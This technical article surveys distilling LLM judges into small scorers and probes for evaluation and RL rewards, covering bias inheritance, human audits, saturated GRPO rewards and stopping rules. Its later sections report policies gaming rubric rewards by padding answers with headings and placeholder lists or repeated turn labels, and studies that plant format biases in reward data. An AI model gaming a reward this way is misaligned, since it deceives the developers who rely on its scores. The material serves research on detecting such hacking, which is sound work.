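Some judges agree with people much less than 90% of the time. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had preferred. Counting only pairs where the judge gave the same verdict after the two pieces were swapped, the best judges were right 68% of the time for code completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits. A scorer that matched the best judge on 95% of those edits would agree with developers on 51% to 61% of them. People found the edits hard too. In a sample of 30, a majority of annotators matched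 the original developer's choice only 67% of the time.

### Test sets and baselines

Test answers should differ from the training answers in the ways that future answers will. UltraFeedback has four answers to each question. If three are used for training and one for testing, the scorer will have learned what a good answer to that question contains, and the measured agreement will be too high. All the answers to a question and its paraphrases should be on the same side of the split.

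If the scorer will need to apply new criteria, the test should include some criteria that were not used in training. Ideally these come from a different dataset, because RubriX did well on new criteria from datasets it had trained on but often did worse than a rival on criteria from other datasets.

The developer should also keep all the answers from at least one model out of training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained a small classifier to tell which of three fine-tuned models had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A small scorer could likewise learn to recognize a certain model's answers and that they usually score well. This would help on a test with the same models but fail on answers from a new model.

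A fidelity figure also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers a 5, so a program that always returned 5 would match it more than half of the time. Other useful baselines predict the score from the answer's length alone, from the question and criterion without the answer, or from the average score of the model that wrote the answer. A scorer that barely beats the length baseline may have learned little besides length.

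Results should be reported separately for each criterion, because pooling them can make a useless scorer score highly. Suppose 95% of answers meet criterion A and 5% meet criterion B, with equally many verdicts on each. A scorer that ignores the answers and always returns "yes" for A and "no" for B has a macro-F1 of 0.95 on the pooled verdicts, but 0.49 on either criterion alone.

To check calibration, the developer groups verdicts by the scorer's probability of a yes. If that probability averages 0.85 in one group but the judge's verdict was yes for only 70% of it, the scorer is overconfident by 15 points. Perfect calibration to the judge doesn't guarantee calibration to people. Suppose the judge reverses people's verdict at random 10% of the time. If people would say yes to a share $p$ of a group, the judge's verdict is yes for $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$ of it. When the judge's share is 0.85, $p$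 is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94, so a scorer that matches the judge perfectly understates how often people would say yes in that group.

### Auditing a sample with people

A second automatic judge can't replace the human audit, because models of different kinds can make the same mistakes. The audit should use a random sample with one answer per question, since several answers to one question tend to fail together and so provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions.

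Suppose people label 100 verdicts and agree with the scorer on 90. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true agreement rates that fit this result. With $\hat p = 0.9$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = 0.885 \pm 0.060$$

or 82.6% to 94.5%. The simpler Wald interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 84.1% to 95.9%. It breaks down near the extremes: if all 100 verdicts agreed, it would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would start at 96.3%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers the Wald interval unrealistic for small test sets and also warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data.

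With 100 labels, it is possible to tell a good scorer from a poor one, but not 88% agreement from 92%. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 3 points either side takes roughly 400 labels, and measuring agreement separately for each criterion takes even more. If the 100 labels cover five criteria, each gets 20, and agreement on 18 of those 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. One careful labelling project needed 12 minutes per verdict. At that rate, 100 labels take 20 hours and 400 take 80.

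The audit can also correct the scorer's averages. Arawjo recommends a method called *prediction-powered inference*, which in its simplest form adds the average human correction to the average score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the scorer's verdict, $h_i$ is the human verdict, $N$ is the number of answers scored and $n$ is the number that people also labelled. Suppose the scorer passes 78% of a chatbot's 5,000 answers. In the audit of 100 answers, it passes 76 and people pass 70. The corrected pass rate is 78 − (76 − 70) = 72%, give or take about 6 points. The 100 human labels alone would give 70%, give or take 9 points, so using the scorer as well reduces the margin of error by about 3 points.

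A developer comparing two chatbots needs audited answers from both, because the scorer may overrate one more than the other. High agreement doesn't remove this risk. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores were most likely to find a false difference when many common measures of agreement were almost perfect, probably because there was little noise to hide a small, consistent bias. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

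### Length and style

A scorer's bias may come from the large judge, the base model, the mixture of training answers or the scorer's small size. To isolate the judge's effect, an experiment has to change the judge and keep everything else the same. Most studies only measure the bias in the finished model.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer minus the accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. The developer should measure this for both the judge and the student, using human preferences to determine which answer is better. If the judge's accuracies are 85% and 75% and the student's are 85% and 55%, the judge has a bias of 10 points and the student has a bias of 30, and copying the judge can't explain the additional 20 points.

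Evidence of length bias is plentiful. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, measured a 17.3% preference for longer responses in language-model judges and a 12.9% preference in people, but tested no students. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which covers only students, reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between reward models' scores and answer length. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better.

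Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, controlled for quality by rewriting answers to add one feature at a time, such as padding, jargon or vagueness. They tested four reward models and three large judges, and collected human preferences on 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They favored lists most strongly, choosing them 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of those pairs. The clearest problems were jargon and vagueness, where disagreement exceeded 50%.

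The reward models' training data partly explains the preferences. When only one of two answers had a list, the label favoured the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. Disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5% after training on extra pairs that marked the padded, vague or otherwise altered answer as worse. But the data mixed labels from several sources, so the study links the bias to the labels but can't attribute it to any particular judge.

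Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately added a bias to a reward model's training data. They first removed every example containing lists from a set of GPT-4-labelled pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. Given the same answer with and without a list, the model preferred the list version 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, about 500 pairs, the preference rose to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

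This is good evidence that a small number of consistent labels can bias a student. It doesn't measure how much bias a real judge passes on, because the planted pairs differed only in format and the labels always favored the same format. When GPT-4 Turbo compared such pairs itself, it chose the list 76% of the time and the bold text 90%.

A student can also end up worse than its teacher, as RM-Distiller's plainly trained student did on the hard subset of RM-Bench. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found the same in many cases when it distilled models trained to avoid misleading cues. Those models weren't reward models, but the result is another reason to test the student directly, even when the judge has passed.

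### Social bias

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested 27 models that score answers, using pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model looked neutral overall, choosing the stereotype 51% of the time, because opposite tendencies cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender, 58% of those about occupations and 43% of those about race. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the reverse.

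The result also depends on the prompt. In a separate test that changed only the pronoun in a sentence, the Skywork model preferred the male version 73% of the time, and adding an explicit instruction reduced this to 61%. A developer should therefore test for social bias with the prompt the scorer will use in practice, and report each group separately.

The study finds bias in the students but doesn't trace it to a judge. Pretraining is a strong alternative explanation. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* trained reward models on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data, and the differences in values between the base models persisted. A developer could therefore remove every bias from the judge's labels and still get a biased scorer.

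Two experiments isolate what a student inherits from its teacher, though neither student is a scorer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of teacher models to give opposing opinions on survey questions about politics, religion and other topics. They then trained small models on the teachers' answers to ordinary reasoning, knowledge and maths questions. In every combination they tested, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers', although the students' training data contained no opinion questions.

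In the second experiment, the student received only scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a hidden preference for one animal and had it score a small model's lists of numbers or invented syllables. Reinforcement learning on those scores shifted the small model towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, text and animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by a few per cent. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Scores alone can evidently transmit a preference unrelated to the task, but a student from a different family than the judge may be less likely to pick it up.

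### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour answers from models related to it. Li and colleagues call this *preference leakage* when the bias reaches a model through training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the results.

Their score measures how much better a small model does with the related judge than with the unrelated one. If the related judge gives it a 60% win rate and the unrelated judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%. The related judge is a fifth above that, so the score is 20%. The final figure averages this over both small models in a pair. For Mistral 7B with GPT-4o and Gemini, the results were:

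| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are probably closer to a worst case than to an average, because GPT-4o and Gemini showed the strongest effect of the three pairs. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral 7B and 1.7% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

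Style seems to be a large part of the cause. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Similarly, in the panels in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), where no judge graded its own answers, judges tended to favor text they found more predictable, and accounting for this removed 61% of the same-family preference. A rubric doesn't necessarily help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges given five criteria ranked their own answers to medical questions 1.22 places closer to first than other judges did, compared with 1.26 places when they were given none.

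All three studies measured bias in large judges. Whether a student inherits it is a separate question, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, isolated that step. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same inputs, with labels and written feedback from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The main test used pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written the better one:

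| Small judge | Correct on flawed GPT-4 answers | Correct on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5 as teacher | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 as teacher | 18.2% | 70.0% |

The student taught by GPT-4 did slightly better than the other student by the usual measure but much worse on GPT-4's own flawed answers. This is the most direct evidence here that a judge's bias passes to a small model trained to grade, but it has two limits. First, the flawed answers were built to fool judges, so the student may have learned GPT-4's general taste for polished text rather than a preference for GPT-4's own writing. Second, the student wrote out feedback, which a small scorer does not do. When Liu and colleagues kept only the examples where both teachers had chosen the same answer, the gap between the two students shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0. Those 5 points must come mainly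 from the written feedback, which is not in the training data of a scorer trained only on numbers.

The easiest precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers. If that isn't possible, the developer can use the human audit to calculate the scorer's average error for each source model. If the scorer overrates only models from the judge's family, it has probably learned the judge's preference for them.

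### When the judge or the answers change

A frozen scorer always gives the same answer the same score. If the provider replaces the judge, the scorer's measured fidelity can drop even though its scores are as valid as before. The essay audit found that average scores changed in all five version updates it tested, so this is likely to happen. The old judge may also be unavailable by the time the developer needs new labels, so it is worth storing a reference set of answers with the original judge's scores and some human labels.

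A change in the incoming answers is more dangerous, because the scorer's validity can fall even if the scorer and the judge stay the same. Suppose the scorer is right about 95% of short answers and 75% of long ones. If 80% of the test answers are short, its accuracy is 91%. If users later start asking for reports and only 40% of answers are short, its accuracy falls to 83%.

The sharpest change comes from training another model on the scorer's output, because training pushes that model toward answers the scorer overrates. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained without the penalty.

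They also prove that no score on a fixed test set can show whether a correction fixed a problem or moved it elsewhere, because two reward models can agree on every answer in the test set and still disagree about the answers outside it that training leads to. They recommend testing on answers from models optimised against the reward model, or on the best of many samples, while tracking several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to meet this standard.

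For routine monitoring, the developer can send a random 200 incoming answers a week to the original judge. If true agreement is 90%, the weekly figure will fall below 86% by chance only about once in 40 weeks, so a lower result is a reasonable trigger for a closer look. A smaller human sample, pooled over several weeks, helps to identify the cause:

| Agreement with the judge | Agreement with people | Likely cause | Response |
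|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The scorer doesn't know the new kind of answer | Have the judge label new answers and retrain |
| Holds | Falls | The judge fails on these answers too | Fix the rubric or replace the judge, then relabel |
| Falls | Holds | The judge has changed | Compare judge versions on the reference set |

A new model writing the answers, a new language, a reworded criterion or a different prompt template justifies relabelling even before any measurement changes. If the reward keeps rising during reinforcement learning while human ratings stay flat, the developer should pause training and label the newest, highest-scoring answers first, because the scorer is most likely to have overrated those.

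## A complete run, from labelled answers to a training reward

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers, trained probes to predict its verdicts, and used the probes as the reward for training another model with reinforcement learning. A probe on a model with 1.7 billion parameters worked well, but larger probes that agreed more closely with GPT-4o produced worse models.

### The rubrics and the probe

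The main dataset has 1,500 science questions. Each has two answers, the original reference answer and one from Qwen3-4B, and its own rubric of 6 to 11 weighted criteria. GPT-4o judged each answer yes or no on every criterion. One question asks for the average time between collisions in a gas. One answer divides the distance between collisions by the most probable speed of the molecules instead of their average speed. It met six of the seven criteria and failed the one about speed, for a weighted score of 0.77.

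For the probe, each criterion gets its own prompt, which ends with "Does the candidate response satisfy this criterion?" A linear classifier uses the frozen Qwen3-1.7B's activations at the last token to estimate the probability of "yes". The answer's reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.

### Three ways to get a verdict

Xie and colleagues compared the probe with two simpler methods that use the same model. In one, the model writes its verdict. In the other, a program compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The table shows macro-F1 against GPT-4o's verdicts on 300 new questions:

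| Model | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

Even the smallest probe agreed with GPT-4o more closely than the largest model's written verdicts did. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on about 18,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts, while the other methods were trained on none. But fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on the same data to write verdicts raised its score only to 0.708. Its score may have been lower because it was trained on whole rubrics but tested on one criterion at a time. On the team's other dataset, where every rubric has six criteria, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts had a weighted accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 87.5% for the probe.

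Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B was far too lenient. In 33.7% of all verdicts, it accepted a criterion that GPT-4o had rejected, and in 4.2% it rejected one that GPT-4o had accepted. The probe's errors were more balanced, at 6.7% and 9.0% respectively. In one example, an answer says only that stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, but the criterion also requires it to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. Qwen3-1.7B's written verdict was yes, while GPT-4o and the probe both returned no.

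### How well the probe generalizes

The probe needed surprisingly few questions. Each one supplies about 15 verdicts, so 50 questions provide roughly 750.

| Training questions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.767 |
| 100 | 0.805 |
| 250 | 0.818 |
| 500 | 0.828 |
| 1,000 | 0.834 |

Answers from unfamiliar models were a bigger problem. When the team added answers from Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B to the test, the probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741. The original answers make up half of this larger test, and the probe matched GPT-4o's verdicts on 84.3% of them. It matched 74.6% overall, which implies about 65% on the new models' answers. The probe's accuracy could also fall during reinforcement learning, because the answers change as the model trains.

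A change of subject reduced performance less. In a separate test, a probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medical rubrics. The medical probe scored 0.702 on science rubrics, compared with 0.754 for the science probe.

### The probe as a reward

For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted a new probe to 500 answers, which GPT-4o labelled for about $2.43. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In GRPO, the model in training, or *policy*, writes several answers to each question (four in this run), and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Over 800 steps, the probe scored about 25,600 answers, which took roughly 190,000 verdicts.

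GPT-4o then graded each trained policy's answers to 100 new questions. The agreement column repeats the macro-F1 scores from the earlier test, which used probes trained on more data.

| Source of the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
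| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

Training clearly helped, but the 1.7B probe's lead over the 8B model's written verdicts is uncertain. The difference of 0.049 is about the size of its standard error if the two scores are independent. The team also trained only one policy with each reward, so another run could give a different result.

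The reduction in judging time is much clearer. The 8B judge used 10.7 times as much judging time as the probe (24.98 hours against 2.33). However, the whole run took only 1.26 times as long with the judge (11 hours 12 minutes against 8 hours 52 minutes), because judging requests ran in parallel and the policy still had to write its answers and update its weights.

Using the small reward model instead of GPT-4o saved little money in absolute terms in this run. GPT-4o would have cost about $124 to grade all 25,600 answers, at the same price per answer as the 500 labels. The study doesn't include a policy trained directly on GPT-4o's verdicts, so it can't show how much quality was lost through distillation.

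### Saturated rewards

Why did the 4B and 8B probes train worse policies? Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave almost every answer full marks, which left GRPO with little to compare. They examined eight groups of four answers from the end of training for three of the rewards:

| Source of the reward | Average reward | Standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
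|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\operatorname{sd}(r)$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out that a group provides no useful signal if all its rewards are equal. Nearly equal rewards can still produce the same advantages as widely spaced ones, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Suppose four answers deserve 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and a saturated scorer returns 0.9998, 0.9996, 0.9994 and 0.9992. The advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 in both cases.

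Now suppose that both scorers rate the best answer 0.0006 too low and the worst answer 0.0006 too high:

| Answer | Spread-out reward | Advantage | Saturated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8994 | 1.34 | 0.9992 | −1.34 |
| Second | 0.7000 | 0.45 | 0.9996 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.5000 | −0.45 | 0.9994 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0.3006 | −1.34 | 0.9998 | 1.34 |

The error has no visible effect on the spread-out rewards. With the saturated rewards, training pushes the policy towards the worst answer as strongly as it should have pushed it towards the best.

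*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this problem and reports better results without the division when rewards are noisy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. But without the division, saturated rewards produce tiny updates, so the policy learns slowly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the slow learning in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, then made a reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. A policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models with more varied scores. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training.

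Saturation is a plausible explanation for the 8B probe's result, but the evidence is weak. A small spread does no harm in GRPO if the probe's errors are equally small, but the study doesn't separate those errors from real differences in quality. It also gives no saturation figures for the 4B probe.

Another problem is that the measurements come from step 800, when the policy had already had plenty of time to learn what the probe rewards. The 8B probe gave the policy's training answers an average of 1.000, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.506 on new questions. One of the policy's answers repeated the label that opens an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored it zero. The policy may have learned to exploit the probe first, and this may have caused the saturation. Measuring the spread at the start of training, as Razin and colleagues did, would help to separate cause from effect.

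A developer could also stretch the rewards over a wider range. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* rescales each criterion's scores within a group, so that a range of 0.92 to 0.98 might become 0.5 to 1. This makes sense for an exact check such as counting wrong characters, where small differences are real, but with a probe it would stretch the errors too.

### Was the comparison fair?

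GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final policies. The 8B judge was not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so some of the probe's lead could come from learning GPT-4o's standards, including its mistakes. That is acceptable if the goal is to reproduce GPT-4o's grading cheaply, but the lead doesn't show that the probe's policy writes better answers. A fairer test would fine-tune the 8B judge on the same labels and have a different model grade the policies. The team had GPT-5 regrade 100 answers, and its verdicts were close to GPT-4o's (macro-F1 0.853), but those answers came from a fixed set, not the trained policies.

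The best evidence against this objection is a blind human audit, in which annotators compared answers from the probe-trained policy and the untrained model on 100 questions. They preferred the trained policy 72 times and the untrained model 6 times, with 13 ties and 9 cases where they were unsure. The annotators were members of the research team, but such a large difference is still hard to explain as a quirk of GPT-4o.

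In the audit, people and GPT-4o also agreed on 69 of the 72 pairs where both had a clear preference. Both nearly always chose the trained policy, so they would agree on about 88% of pairs by chance, and Cohen's kappa is 0.64. More importantly, the audit didn't include the policy trained with the 8B judge, so it supports the claim that training with the probe worked, but not that the probe worked better than the larger judge.

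The model also improved on a test with fixed correct answers. Its accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8% after training with the probe. The baseline is again the untrained model.

### Over-optimization

*Over-optimization* happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of writing better answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as training that increases the judge's bias in favour of the answers instead of their true quality. With a distilled scorer, the policy can exploit the small model's errors as well as the judge's. Suppose an answer has a quality of 0.60 and the scorer overrates it by 0.10, giving 0.70. If training lowers the quality to 0.55 but raises the overrating to 0.40, the score rises to 0.95. Best-of-n selection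 also favours overrated answers, but a policy can learn to write them every time.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the same test answers. On medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. If Claude were only stricter by a constant amount, its scores would have been lower throughout but would still have risen. By the end, the policy was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

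The strength of the training judge makes a large difference. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three leading models to check the criteria that a policy had newly met according to its training judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these gains that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. The 1.7B probe's 84% agreement with GPT-4o is closer to the weaker judge's figure, although the two tests used different references.

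About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several requirements, and the answer met only some of them. Splitting such criteria before labelling should therefore reduce these errors.

But even a perfect scorer can't fix an incomplete rubric. The panel of three models preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions when it graded with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims.

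### Fresh labels

The most direct safeguard is to have the large judge label the policy's current answers during training and update the small scorer. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter judge and small scorers of 70 and 160 million parameters. They ran four rounds:

1. The latest policy writes pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions.
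2. The judge picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new small scorer learns from the judge's choices.
4. A policy trains on the small scorer's output.

The best results came from training each scorer on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original state each time. Restarting mattered because badly over-optimized policies rarely recovered, even with a better scorer. The judge's average score for the policy eventually fell below zero with only one round, but stayed positive with four. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimization remained.

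*RoboAlign-R1* (2026) uses fresh labels to train a model that generates robot videos. Its large judge takes about 2.8 seconds to score a video, while the small scorer takes 20 milliseconds, so the judge scores only a batch of new videos at regular intervals.

Fresh labels for a text probe can be very cheap. At the price Xie and colleagues paid, labelling another 500 answers after every 100 steps would have added about $17 to their 800-step run. Labels on the policy's own answers may also reduce saturation. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, scores for the starting policy's answers had twice the variance when the reward model was trained entirely on those answers rather than on other models' answers.

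### Independent checks and stopping rules

Fresh labels from the same judge don't correct that judge's biases, so a different judge should check the policy. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) switches to another model from the same provider for its final test. A model from a different provider would be safer, since related models are more likely to share biases. This second judge should also compare some answers without the rubric, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues discovered that their trained policy had become worse overall.

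These checks are most useful during training, when the developer can still stop. In the science experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% but averaged only 50.4% over the last 200 steps. Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on any one of them, raised the late average to 57.4%. Keeping the best checkpoint would have helped more. A developer can do both, since a scorer with sub-scores makes it easy to leave criteria out of the total.

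A reasonable stopping rule is to save checkpoints regularly, have the independent judge grade each one on the same held-out questions, and stop when the score has fallen for several checks in a row. With 100 questions, the scores in the probe study had a margin of error of about 0.07, so a small decline could easily be noise. The developer should also test the chosen checkpoint on new questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* chose its checkpoints by their average on the same 15 benchmarks it used to report results, so its reported scores are probably a little too high.

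If an independent judge is too expensive, the policy's own probabilities can give a warning. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much its probability for those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A margin of 100 steps is rough, since the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at about step 200 on one medical benchmark, but the training judge's own score gave no warning.

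A model can also be trained on rubrics without a scorer. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Only the copy was given the rubric. Across four models, this raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The new method made no judge requests, compared with about a million for GRPO on the medical data. But GRPO did better in some settings when it used a stronger judge.
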